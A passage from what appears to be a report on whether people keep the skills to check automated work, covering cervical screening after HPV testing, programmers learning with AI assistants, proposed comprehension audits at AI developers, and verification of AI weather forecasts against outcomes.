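Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most, if not all, cervical cancers. In the newer method, a machine tests each sample for the high-risk types. If it finds none, the woman returns to routine screening and nobody makes a slide. If it finds the virus, a screener reads a slide from the same sample. Women with abnormal cells go straight to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. The others have another test after 12 months and, if the virus is still there, a third a year later. A third positive result leads to colposcopy whatever the slide shows.

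The case for the change was strong. According to *Introduction and programme policy*, part of England's colposcopy guidance, randomised trials reported in 2009, 2014 and 2019 showed that the virus test detects more precancerous disease than slide reading does. Cancer usually takes at least ten years to develop after infection, so women who test negative can also wait longer between tests. The change removed most of the need to search millions of virus-free samples for rare abnormal cells, which was difficult work that took years to learn.

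### How much work disappeared

English laboratories examined 3.2 million slides in 2014–15, according to *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories* (PHE Screening, 2016), a notice from the public health agency. A model based on the number of virus tests and the share that were positive estimates 479,125 slides for 2023–24, a fall of 85%. The Royal College of Pathologists (RCPath) cites an official estimate of a smaller fall, about 70%. In Australia, the number fell by 82%, from 2.2 million slides a year to 400,000, according to *The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia on the pathology sector* (Bavor, Machalek and Nightingale, 2023).

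England had 59 laboratories reading slides in 2016. The number fell from 45 to eight over the 2019–20 financial year, according to *Appendix J* of NHS Digital's official screening statistics.

The fall in staff is harder to measure. *Change for Cytology*, an editorial in the professional magazine *The Biomedical Scientist*, forecast that the number of British laboratories would fall by about 80%, with a corresponding fall in staff. Bavor and colleagues analysed interviews with 24 people, many of whom said that Australian laboratories had to make most of their cytologists redundant.

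Staff began leaving before the virus test arrived. NHS Digital reports that English laboratories had trouble keeping and recruiting people once it was clear the work would shrink, and that results had slowed severely since 2016–17. The health service responded by expanding virus testing early at its pilot sites, which freed their screeners to help with other laboratories' slides. Afterwards, the British Association for Cytopathology published *Calling all cytology screeners*, an appeal for screeners to consider retraining to take breast X-rays, which would have kept them in the health service but ended their work reading slides.

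Australia had planned to switch in May 2017 but postponed the change to December, after laboratories had already cut staff. One interviewee described hiring and training inexperienced people to cover the extra seven months, while existing staff were often absent and had "switched off". Several people failed quality checks, and the laboratory had to review a whole year's work. This is one person's account, and it concerns morale and inexperience more than fading skill, but it does show that announcing a replacement can damage human work while patients still depend on it.

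### A minimum of 1,500 slides a year

In England, anyone who does the first reading of slides must read at least 1,500 a year to maintain their skill, even if they work part-time. Biomedical scientists with an advanced diploma in the subject must report or review at least 750. Australian laboratories must use a set of programme indicators and numerical standards, according to RCPAQAP (2025), a pathology quality assurance body.

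The English rule limits how many people can stay in practice. Under the guidance, laboratories divide their yearly number of slides by 1,500 to find the most screeners they may have. For the whole country, that maximum would have been about 2,100 in 2014–15 and would be about 320 now.

The actual number of readers is well below this limit. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (2024) covered all 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales. These laboratories read 548,224 slides a year and had at least 76 cytology screeners and about 88 biomedical scientists doing first readings. That is an average of about 3,300 slides each, more than twice the English minimum. Some senior staff also do first readings, but even if all 60 staff who check abnormal slides took an equal share, the average would be about 2,400.

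The readers who stayed probably get plenty of practice, because by the English rule there are enough slides to keep about 365 people practised, roughly twice the number who now do first readings. The laboratories have trouble finding and training readers. Every laboratory with vacancies said that all roles were hard to fill. Twenty of the 76 screeners expected to retire within five years, while eight people were training to be screeners. The outlook was better among biomedical scientists, with nine expected retirements and at least 19 trainees.

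The senior posts look more fragile. Sixteen of the 42 consultant biomedical scientists, who report abnormal slides, expected to retire within five years. One survey comment said there was no longer a pool of senior staff to recruit from. Nine laboratories also taught junior doctors in the early years of specialist training. The number of these trainees had grown at six of the laboratories since 2018–19, and four said they lacked the capacity to train.

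The survey's organisers wanted evidence that digital slide reading was needed, so they had a reason to emphasise shortages. They also give no earlier headcount for comparison. The age of the workforce was already a concern in their 2017 survey, so the virus test did not create the whole problem.

### More disease on fewer slides

The slides that the virus test replaced were mostly those with the fewest abnormalities. England's pilot of the test shows how much this changed the mix of slides left to read. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) compared 931,539 women screened by slide first with 403,269 screened by virus test first, at six laboratories between 2013 and 2016.

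When slides were read first, 1.3% of them were high-grade, or about 20 in every 1,500. Based on the published counts, that rose to about 11%, or some 164 in 1,500, when the virus test came first. The chest films left over by an AI in the earlier example showed disease more often for the same reason. The share of high-grade slides has since fallen, perhaps partly because vaccinated women have reached screening age. A rough calculation from national figures for 2023–24 gives about 5%, or 75 in 1,500, still nearly four times the old rate.

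A reader who meets the minimum therefore sees far more serious disease than one who met it before the change. Readers have lost practice in staying alert through hundreds of normal slides and in knowing how much healthy samples vary. A screener needs less of both when about a third of slides are abnormal, as in the pilot.

### Knowing that the virus is there

Readers now know that every woman whose slide they examine has tested positive for the virus. This could make them look more carefully or mistake harmless changes for disease. In the pilot, the same staff read both kinds of slide, so differences in skill between readers can't explain the results.

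When readers knew the virus was present, the odds that a screened woman would be referred straight to colposcopy for abnormal cells were 16% higher. Most of the increase came from borderline and low-grade results. The odds of finding serious precancerous disease or cancer at those colposcopies also rose, by 17%, and a colposcopy was at least as likely as before to find them. Among women aged 50 to 64 with high-grade slides, the share with confirmed disease increased from 71% to 83%. Rebolj and colleagues think knowing about the virus helped readers distinguish real disease from the effects of ageing.

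Later tests would probably have found some of the extra cases anyway, because laboratories that referred more women immediately referred fewer after the repeat tests. The women were also not randomly assigned to the two methods, although the researchers adjusted for age and deprivation.

Other papers treat knowing the virus result as a source of error. *Self-collection for primary HPV screening using dry swabs*, a 2025 review, says it biases readers towards calling positive women's cells abnormal. *Koilocytosis in LSIL Cytology Has Limited Predictive Value for CIN2+*, a 2026 paper, links virus-first screening to more false alarms on slides. The English results suggest that the extra abnormal reports are not mostly mistakes, at least in a closely supervised programme. Readers elsewhere may behave differently. Rebolj and colleagues cite an Italian study in which the share of virus-positive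 women with slides read as abnormal ranged from 20% to 57% across ten centres.

The pilot can't show whether readers lost skill after the volume of slides fell, because its staff still read large numbers of ordinary slides. Later national figures are hard to interpret. NHS Digital's *Section 2* of the 2023–24 statistics gives the share of women with high-grade slides whose biopsy confirmed serious disease. This share ranged from 69.5% to 89.7% across the eight laboratories in one year and from 66.5% to 89.1% in the next. Less accurate reading could cause a small drop like this, but so could vaccination, by making disease rarer. The figure also doesn't measure how much disease readers missed.

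Merging the laboratories has made their results harder to judge. The programme used to investigate any laboratory whose results fell outside the 5th to 95th percentiles. NHS Digital says this no longer works with only eight laboratories, so it publishes the full range without applying a standard while officials review the method.

Everyone who reports cervical slides in England must take part in an external scheme that tests how they interpret them. This scheme may be a better source of evidence. If it has kept its old slides and scores, its organisers could give the same slides to today's readers and compare their scores with the old ones.

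### Errors on each side of the virus test

Readers can catch only some of the errors in this system. If the virus test gives a false positive, a reader may find normal cells and spare the woman an immediate colposcopy. If the test misses an infection, there is no slide to read, so more practice reading slides can't help.

Laboratories check the test in other ways. Every run includes a known positive and a known negative sample, and some machines also confirm that each sample contains enough human cells. A national audit examines the history of women who develop cervical cancer. The virus test's operators don't need to be good at reading cells for any of this, but reviewing a cancer patient's old slides does require that skill.

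Slide readers often miss disease, but their misses are less dangerous than they used to be because virus-positive women are now tested again sooner. In the pilot, 28% of the serious disease found in these women was found only at the repeat tests, after a first slide had looked normal. Under the old method, those women would have waited three or five years for their next test. The repeat tests help only women who come back, and about 15% missed at least one.

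### Software for the slides that remain

Laboratories are now considering AI for the remaining slides. A scanner photographs the whole slide, software analyses the image, and a person reviews the result. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), from the Institute of Biomedical Science, a British professional body, supports a controlled introduction. It relies on a modelled estimate that Hologic's Genius system would cut average reading and reporting time from 12.9 minutes a slide to 4.0. This would save England 71,309 staff hours a year, or 69%.

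The model assumes, but did not test, that readers using Genius are as accurate as readers at a microscope. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Cancer Screening Programme*, describe computer-assisted reading as equal to manual reading overall, with mixed results across studies. The institute developed its earlier position at a meeting with Hologic, but now wants independent evaluation and no preference for any supplier.

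As of July 2026, Britain's national screening committee had not recommended AI-assisted slide reading for routine use. Scotland had approved it in principle, provided a trial there shows it is no worse than current practice. Ireland's national laboratory is running a feasibility study (Wright, 2026, *Exploring AI in cervical screening*).

The shortage of slide readers is a large part of the argument for the software and part of why laboratories now want it. The institute counts 60 vacancies among 426 posts and reports that vacancies could reach 28% within five years. The virus test made the profession smaller and less attractive, but laboratories would still need readers to notice when the AI is wrong.

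The institute wants trained staff to remain responsible for every result, and microscopes to stay available for slides the scanner can't handle. One published estimate is that 2.3% of slides are unreadable, which would be about 11,000 a year in England. With a minimum of 1,500 slides per person, that is enough to keep seven people in practice. Officials would have to decide whether reviewing images on a screen also counts towards the minimum. If the software chooses which cells a reader looks at, these reviews would give little practice in finding the cells it overlooks.

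The repeat virus tests would provide some protection that doesn't depend on readers' skill. If the AI and its reader both miss disease, the woman should still have another test within about a year. Laboratories could also count how often serious disease turns up after the AI classified a slide as normal, but that count would arrive late and leave out women who don't return.

Laboratories could get an answer sooner by having people read a random tenth of slides under the microscope without seeing the AI's result. In England this would be about 48,000 slides a year, enough for 32 readers to meet the minimum. Reading them at 12.9 minutes each would take about 10,300 hours, a seventh of the time Genius would save according to the model.

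## Programmers learning to find faults in AI-written code

The trials with radiology residents mostly measured how well they read scans, not whether they could find an AI's mistakes. Experiments with coding assistants have tested this more directly, though these assistants are not specialist AI, since the language models behind them also write essays and answer general questions. Researchers randomly assigned programmers to work with or without an assistant, then took it away and tested whether they could read code and diagnose its errors. Programmers need those skills to check an AI's code and, like trainee doctors, may never acquire them if the AI does the work.

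### An hour with an unfamiliar library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to work with Trio, a package of ready-made code for the programming language Python. Trio lets a program keep working while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. The engineers used Python regularly but did not know Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two features, and the researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They had known about the quiz while coding, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

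Engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Some in the group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The engineers without AI made more errors as they worked, including some from misunderstanding parts of Trio that the quiz later tested. Anthropic, the AI company that published a summary of the study, suggests that these engineers got better at debugging by fixing the errors themselves.

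The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes on task | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
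| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%, so they account for the whole deficit. The people who had left the debugging to the assistant scored lowest.

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the results are weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning. More capable engineers may ask better questions. Seven of the 12 high scorers also never asked for code, so they did much the same work as the engineers without AI.

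The experiment covered one library in one short session, followed immediately by the quiz. An engineer who scored 50% might have caught up with another hour's practice, so the result shows slower learning rather than a permanent failure to learn. The experiment also did not test whether anyone could catch the assistant's own mistakes, which is harder than answering a quiz question about an error because nobody tells a reviewer where to look.

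Goedecke writes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that the paper came from the fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant. The company has little reason to exaggerate harm from such tools, which makes the main result more credible. The evidence is weakest for the finding that suits Anthropic better, that the harm depends on how people use the assistant.

### When an agent edits the code

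Coding agents, a newer kind of tool, edit a programmer's files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

The agent users built more accurate websites in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then added features with only the chatbot to help, and the agent users did no worse than the others. Balepur and colleagues think the agent users started with better code, which made up for their weaker understanding of it.

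The study supports Shen and Tamkin's result but does not replicate it, because it had no group working without AI and asked students about their own code rather than a new skill. It is also weaker evidence about fault-finding than the overall scores suggest. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is probably the closest of the four to tracing a fault.

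Careful review seemed to help, though the students who did it also knew more about web programming beforehand. The seven who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted changes by typing their next request. Even the careful students scored below the chatbot group's average.

### Days, months and years later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 first-year students immediately after three short programming tasks and again 48 hours later. Students who had used ChatGPT for the tasks scored 89% for their code, while those who had used web search scored 69%. On questions about the tasks, the ChatGPT users scored 41% in the first test and 39% in the second, while the web search users scored 53% and 52%. The questions tested what students remembered about the tasks, not their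 ability to find faults. Bergh and Vassar also cite an early experiment with Python beginners in which AI help made no significant difference to retention, either immediately or a week later.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among users who had also entered elite contests that ban AI, the link was smaller and not statistically significant.

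Yao interprets this to mean that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than to avoid practising. That is plausible, but somebody who chose easier problems would produce the same pattern. The shift towards this style of practice also didn't closely coincide with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

Randomised trials in other subjects last longer. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Some trainees can therefore learn faster with AI and others learn less, even when the average doesn't change.

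Yao also reports a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on an exam taken without AI, while a version that gave hints raised practice grades without that loss. This is better evidence that the kind of help matters than the results from Shen and Tamkin's small groups, because the students did not choose which version they got.

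Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a coding agent can make that decision too. Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether this difference matters.

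### Giving up sooner

Finding a fault can take hours of fruitless searching, so a programmer also needs persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on persistence with 1,222 people. The tasks were fractions and reading comprehension, not programming. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. The other group worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

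| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could meet that requirement by copying the AI's answers. Before the second experiment, they screened everyone with an unaided test. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

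In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison can't show that asking for answers caused the lower score.

Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the participants were more likely making less effort, or had missed the practice that the other group got from the earlier problems. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, and a programmer responsible for a product has more reason to keep going. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with daily use.

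### Asking staff to explain their work

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that companies developing the most advanced AI test whether staff understand the work they approve. These tests, called comprehension audits, examine the staff rather than the AI's outputs. AI already writes most new code at these companies.

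Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team behind it for about 90 minutes at short notice. Staff could use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. They would need to explain in depth how the design and code work, how the code can fail and why they made their main decisions. They would need to be familiar with the results, but would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. No one person would need to know everything, as long as somebody on the team could answer on each important point.

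The auditors would be outside experts with long-term access to the company, though a company could start with an internal team. If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood that work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release products. Individuals would not be disciplined, which should reduce the temptation to bluff.

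Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of projects would fail. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting briefing the auditors and giving them access. If only 5% of projects would fail, a 90% chance of finding a failure would take 45 audits and, at the same rate, about 2,000 auditor hours.

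Evidence that understanding is declining comes from open-source AI projects, whose code and reviews are public. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human review comments per line fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor came to submit nearly three times as much code. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over far more code. Some of that code may need little comment, so the drop is only a rough sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

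### Tests and AI reviewers

The programmers at these companies might reply that they no longer need to read the code because they can run it against automated tests, which feed a program an input and check the output, and have a second AI review it. Some already work this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Some evidence supports him. The agent users in Balepur's study did as well at extending their websites as the students who understood their code better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which code written with AI help was no harder for later developers to maintain.

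This is a serious objection, because running a program gives evidence that does not come from the AI that wrote it, while a radiologist cannot try out a reading in the same way. But a test catches only the failures that somebody thought to test for. If one AI writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. A second AI trained in a similar way may share that misunderstanding, just as the airspeed indicators in the Boeing 747 test were all wrong together.

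Finding faults also requires knowing what the program should do. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they lose track of this more often when they program with AI. They also reported stepping through code with a debugger less, but finding and fixing bugs about as often as before. If these reports are accurate, the AI is presumably doing more of the diagnosis, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

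Bodkin and colleagues answer that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves it adequate. But nobody has proved that human review is adequate either, and a team could explain its design well enough to pass a comprehension audit and still miss a bug. A company could compare the methods by planting known faults in AI-written code and counting how many the tests find, how many more an AI reviewer finds, and how many of the rest a person finds by reading. The last count measures what human reading still adds, at least for the kinds of fault the company planted.

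## AI weather forecasts and daily checks against outcomes

Every weather forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, whereas programmers have to devise tests for AI-written code. If an AI predicts 31°C in Madrid on Thursday, a thermometer there will show on Thursday how far off it was. The person checking doesn't have to forecast better than the AI, so weather is a good place to look for a substitute for expert review.

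AI weather forecasts are unusually easy to judge by their results. A global model forecasts the weather at hundreds of thousands of points, often four times a day, and each forecast can be checked within about two weeks at most. Instruments record the actual weather, so the check depends little on anyone's opinion. The forecast also does not change the weather, whereas a hospital alert may prompt treatment that prevents the outcome it predicted.

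A weather station also records the temperature whether or not the AI predicted anything unusual. Unlike missed polyps, missed heatwaves therefore appear in the records, and analysts can count them as well as the heatwaves the AI wrongly predicted.

### Equations and learned patterns

A physical forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the day it is forecasting.

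An AI model learns from past weather instead. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the system built by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on one AI chip. According to ECMWF (2025), a forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy the physical model needs.

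AIFS still relies on the physical model for its starting point, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere called an analysis. ECMWF produces the analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range physical forecast. AIFS was also trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made in a similar way.

### How to score a forecast

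Analysts often use the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. For example, suppose a town's record July temperature is 35°C. Four July days look equally likely beforehand to break the record, and their temperatures turn out to be 30, 30, 30 and 38°C.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (°C) | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 30, 38, 30, 38 |
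| Root mean square error, all four days | 3.5°C | 4.0°C |
| Error on the record day | 6°C | 0°C |
| Records missed | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 |

The cautious model scores better over the four days as a whole but much worse on the day that matters most. We would expect this from training that minimises squared error, because the best single guess is then the average of the possible temperatures, weighted by their probability. If there is a one-in-four chance of 38°C and the temperature will otherwise be 30°C, that average is 32°C, so the forecast gives no warning of a record.

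Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving probabilities. They run a model many times with small variations to produce an ensemble, and use the share of runs that break the record as the probability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0, so a lower score is better. An ensemble that gave a 25% chance of a record on each of the four days would score 0.19, while both models in the table would score 0.25.

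### ECMWF's results

ECMWF put AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. It runs both alongside its physical model. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the AI versions are more accurate than the physical model for most conditions at the surface and higher up, with errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range. For rain, the gain is half a day to a day, so an AI forecast five days ahead is about as accurate as a physical forecast four to four and a half days ahead.

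AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than the physical model but tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is also coarser, at 31 km compared with 9 km. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes the physical model as indispensable for fine detail. A May 2026 upgrade added waves and snow cover to the AI forecasts, and ECMWF reports that its AI wave forecasts are substantially better than the physical ones in the medium range.

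ECMWF evaluates its own models, but it built both the AI and the physics-based ones, and the national weather services that use them can check the results. Representatives of those services agreed in October 2025 that AI forecasts were more accurate for many conditions.

### Rain from a clear sky

A model's average score can improve even while some of its forecasts are absurd. After its launch, AIFS Single repeatedly predicted rain at the same points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure with no cloud. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* puts the false rain at 1 or 2 mm on a typical day but as much as 25 mm on some days. ECMWF (2026) calls the fault "Rain Pox" in its slides.

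ECMWF traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to soil moisture, which taught the model an unphysical link between wet soil and rain. Its developers cut that weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the model. The false rain disappeared, but overall skill was about the same as before, so anyone who looked only at overall scores would have had little reason to prefer the corrected model. ECMWF (2025) dates the fix to 31 July, five months after the launch.

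A person who knows that rain needs cloud could have recognised this error without waiting for a rain gauge, even if they couldn't forecast better than AIFS. An earlier version had produced negative rainfall, and more rain from showers than in total. Moldovan and colleagues built limits into the model that make both errors impossible. Software can apply rules like these to every forecast, but the rules can't catch a forecast that is physically plausible but wrong.

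Fixing a model's faults also takes expertise. Magnusson, who presented ECMWF's evaluation work, notes that AI models require different repair strategies from physical models. His team keeps searching AIFS for strange behaviour, which is work that scoreboards don't replace.

### Record heat, cold and wind

The most dangerous weather is too rare to affect an average much. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against ECMWF's high-resolution physical model, HRES. They counted a record whenever conditions at a point on land went beyond the extreme for that calendar month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so there were far fewer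 separate events.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every range. The AI models underestimated heat records, and the error grew as temperatures rose further above the old record. It was as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme weather in their training data. The models also tended to fail on the same events, so comparing them with each other would have exposed few of these errors.

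Scoring only the days when a record occurred favours a model that predicts records too often, as the bold model does in the example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and report that HRES also did better on measures that count false alarms. A later preprint co-written by Zhang, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reaches a less clear-cut conclusion. It compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. Its published rates for heat give these approximate counts per 100 records that occurred, pooling forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

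| | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES correctly forecasts about twice as many heat records as Aurora but raises nine times as many false alarms. By these counts, HRES is the better choice for a city if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. One of the scores that Biegert and colleagues used can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, and on that score the AI models beat HRES at longer ranges. A health service planning for deadly heat would probably need to penalise misses more heavily than false alarms.

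The city could also issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree or two of the record. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about coming extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The models differed mainly in how readily they predicted a record. Another 2026 study, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, corrected for such differences and found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

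### AI ensembles and record heat

All these comparisons used single forecasts. Zhang and colleagues thought AI ensembles would probably have the same trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same past data. Two of them still suspected this in June 2026, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026).

In the first large test on heat, however, AI models did better than the physical model. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for record heat were 21% and 24% better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every run in the physical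 ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

Weather services usually use a physical ensemble's past errors to correct it statistically before they issue a forecast. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction, the share of records beyond every run fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. The physical ensemble's Brier score improved by 14%, so the AI ensembles still led, but by less.

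The answer also depends on which heat records one accepts as real. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis as their main reference standard and found 795,818 heat records in it. ERA5 had 622,799 for the same year, and only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles had been tuned to the operational analysis, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead when measured against ERA5. To help resolve the disagreement, the researchers also compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles scored better there too, by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% three and a half days ahead, but about half of the station records were hotter than anything in the AI ensembles.

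This is good evidence that AI ensembles now forecast record heat at least as well as physical ones, and probably better. The evidence covers one year and doesn't include cold or wind records, and the physical ensemble has since moved to a finer grid.

### When outcomes are enough

These researchers found the AI models' weaknesses by comparing many forecasts with outcomes. This required knowledge of meteorology and statistics, and they had to decide which events to count, how to weigh misses against false alarms, and which data to trust. Such comparisons can therefore replace expert review of individual outputs when choosing between forecasting systems.

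A model's good record doesn't show whether tonight's forecast is right, though. A farmer who uses forecasts all season to decide when to spray crops can tolerate some bad ones, so the model's average accuracy is a reasonable guide. A coastal town that must decide once whether to evacuate ahead of a cyclone can't wait to see whether the forecast was right. It needs case-level review by someone who knows from past outcomes that AIFS tends to make cyclones too weak, and who checks tonight's forecast with that in mind.

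Checking AI predictions against outcomes can replace reviewing each one when a single error is tolerable, new cases resemble those already scored, and the score reflects how much errors harm the user. Weather forecasting meets these conditions on most days but is least likely to meet them during a record-breaking storm.

### What the AI models still depend on

A weather service that retired its physical model would lose its backup. AIFS would have no analysis to start from, and its developers would have no new physical reconstructions to train it on. They would also find it harder to explain changes in skill, such as the small drop that ECMWF's advisers noted in AIFS and similar AI models over the year to October 2025. Comparing the AI models with a physical model run on the same days helps to show whether the weather became harder to predict or the AI models became less reliable.

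Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the US weather agency is also using AI models to supplement its physical ones. The deputy director of its modelling centre attributes much of the AI models' gain in skill to training on analysis data, which came mainly from the older systems.

That dependence may weaken. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental AI that forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that a version of it reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day. The reconstruction was coarse and made hurricanes too weak, and ECMWF still regards conventional reconstructions as the trusted foundation for training. Even a fully successful version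 would need satellites, weather stations, and people who can tell a faulty temperature reading from a real heatwave.

### Forecasters' own skills

These studies score models, so they don't show whether human forecasters are gaining or losing skill. Wessel and colleagues point out that meteorologists' judgement is part of the process that produces a public forecast, and they recommend testing the whole process.

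Weather services could measure forecasters' skill more easily than hospitals can measure doctors'. On randomly chosen days, a forecaster would write down the chance of a severe event after seeing the observations and the physics-based forecast, but before seeing the AI's. The service would score that forecast, the AI's and the one the forecaster finally issued against the actual weather. Over several years, the scores would show whether forecasters were getting worse at forecasting without AI and whether their changes still improved the AI's forecasts. The service should score severe weather separately, because a forecaster who adds nothing on ordinary days may still notice when a forecast makes a cyclone too weak.

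## Sepsis alerts and monitoring when outcomes are late or disputed

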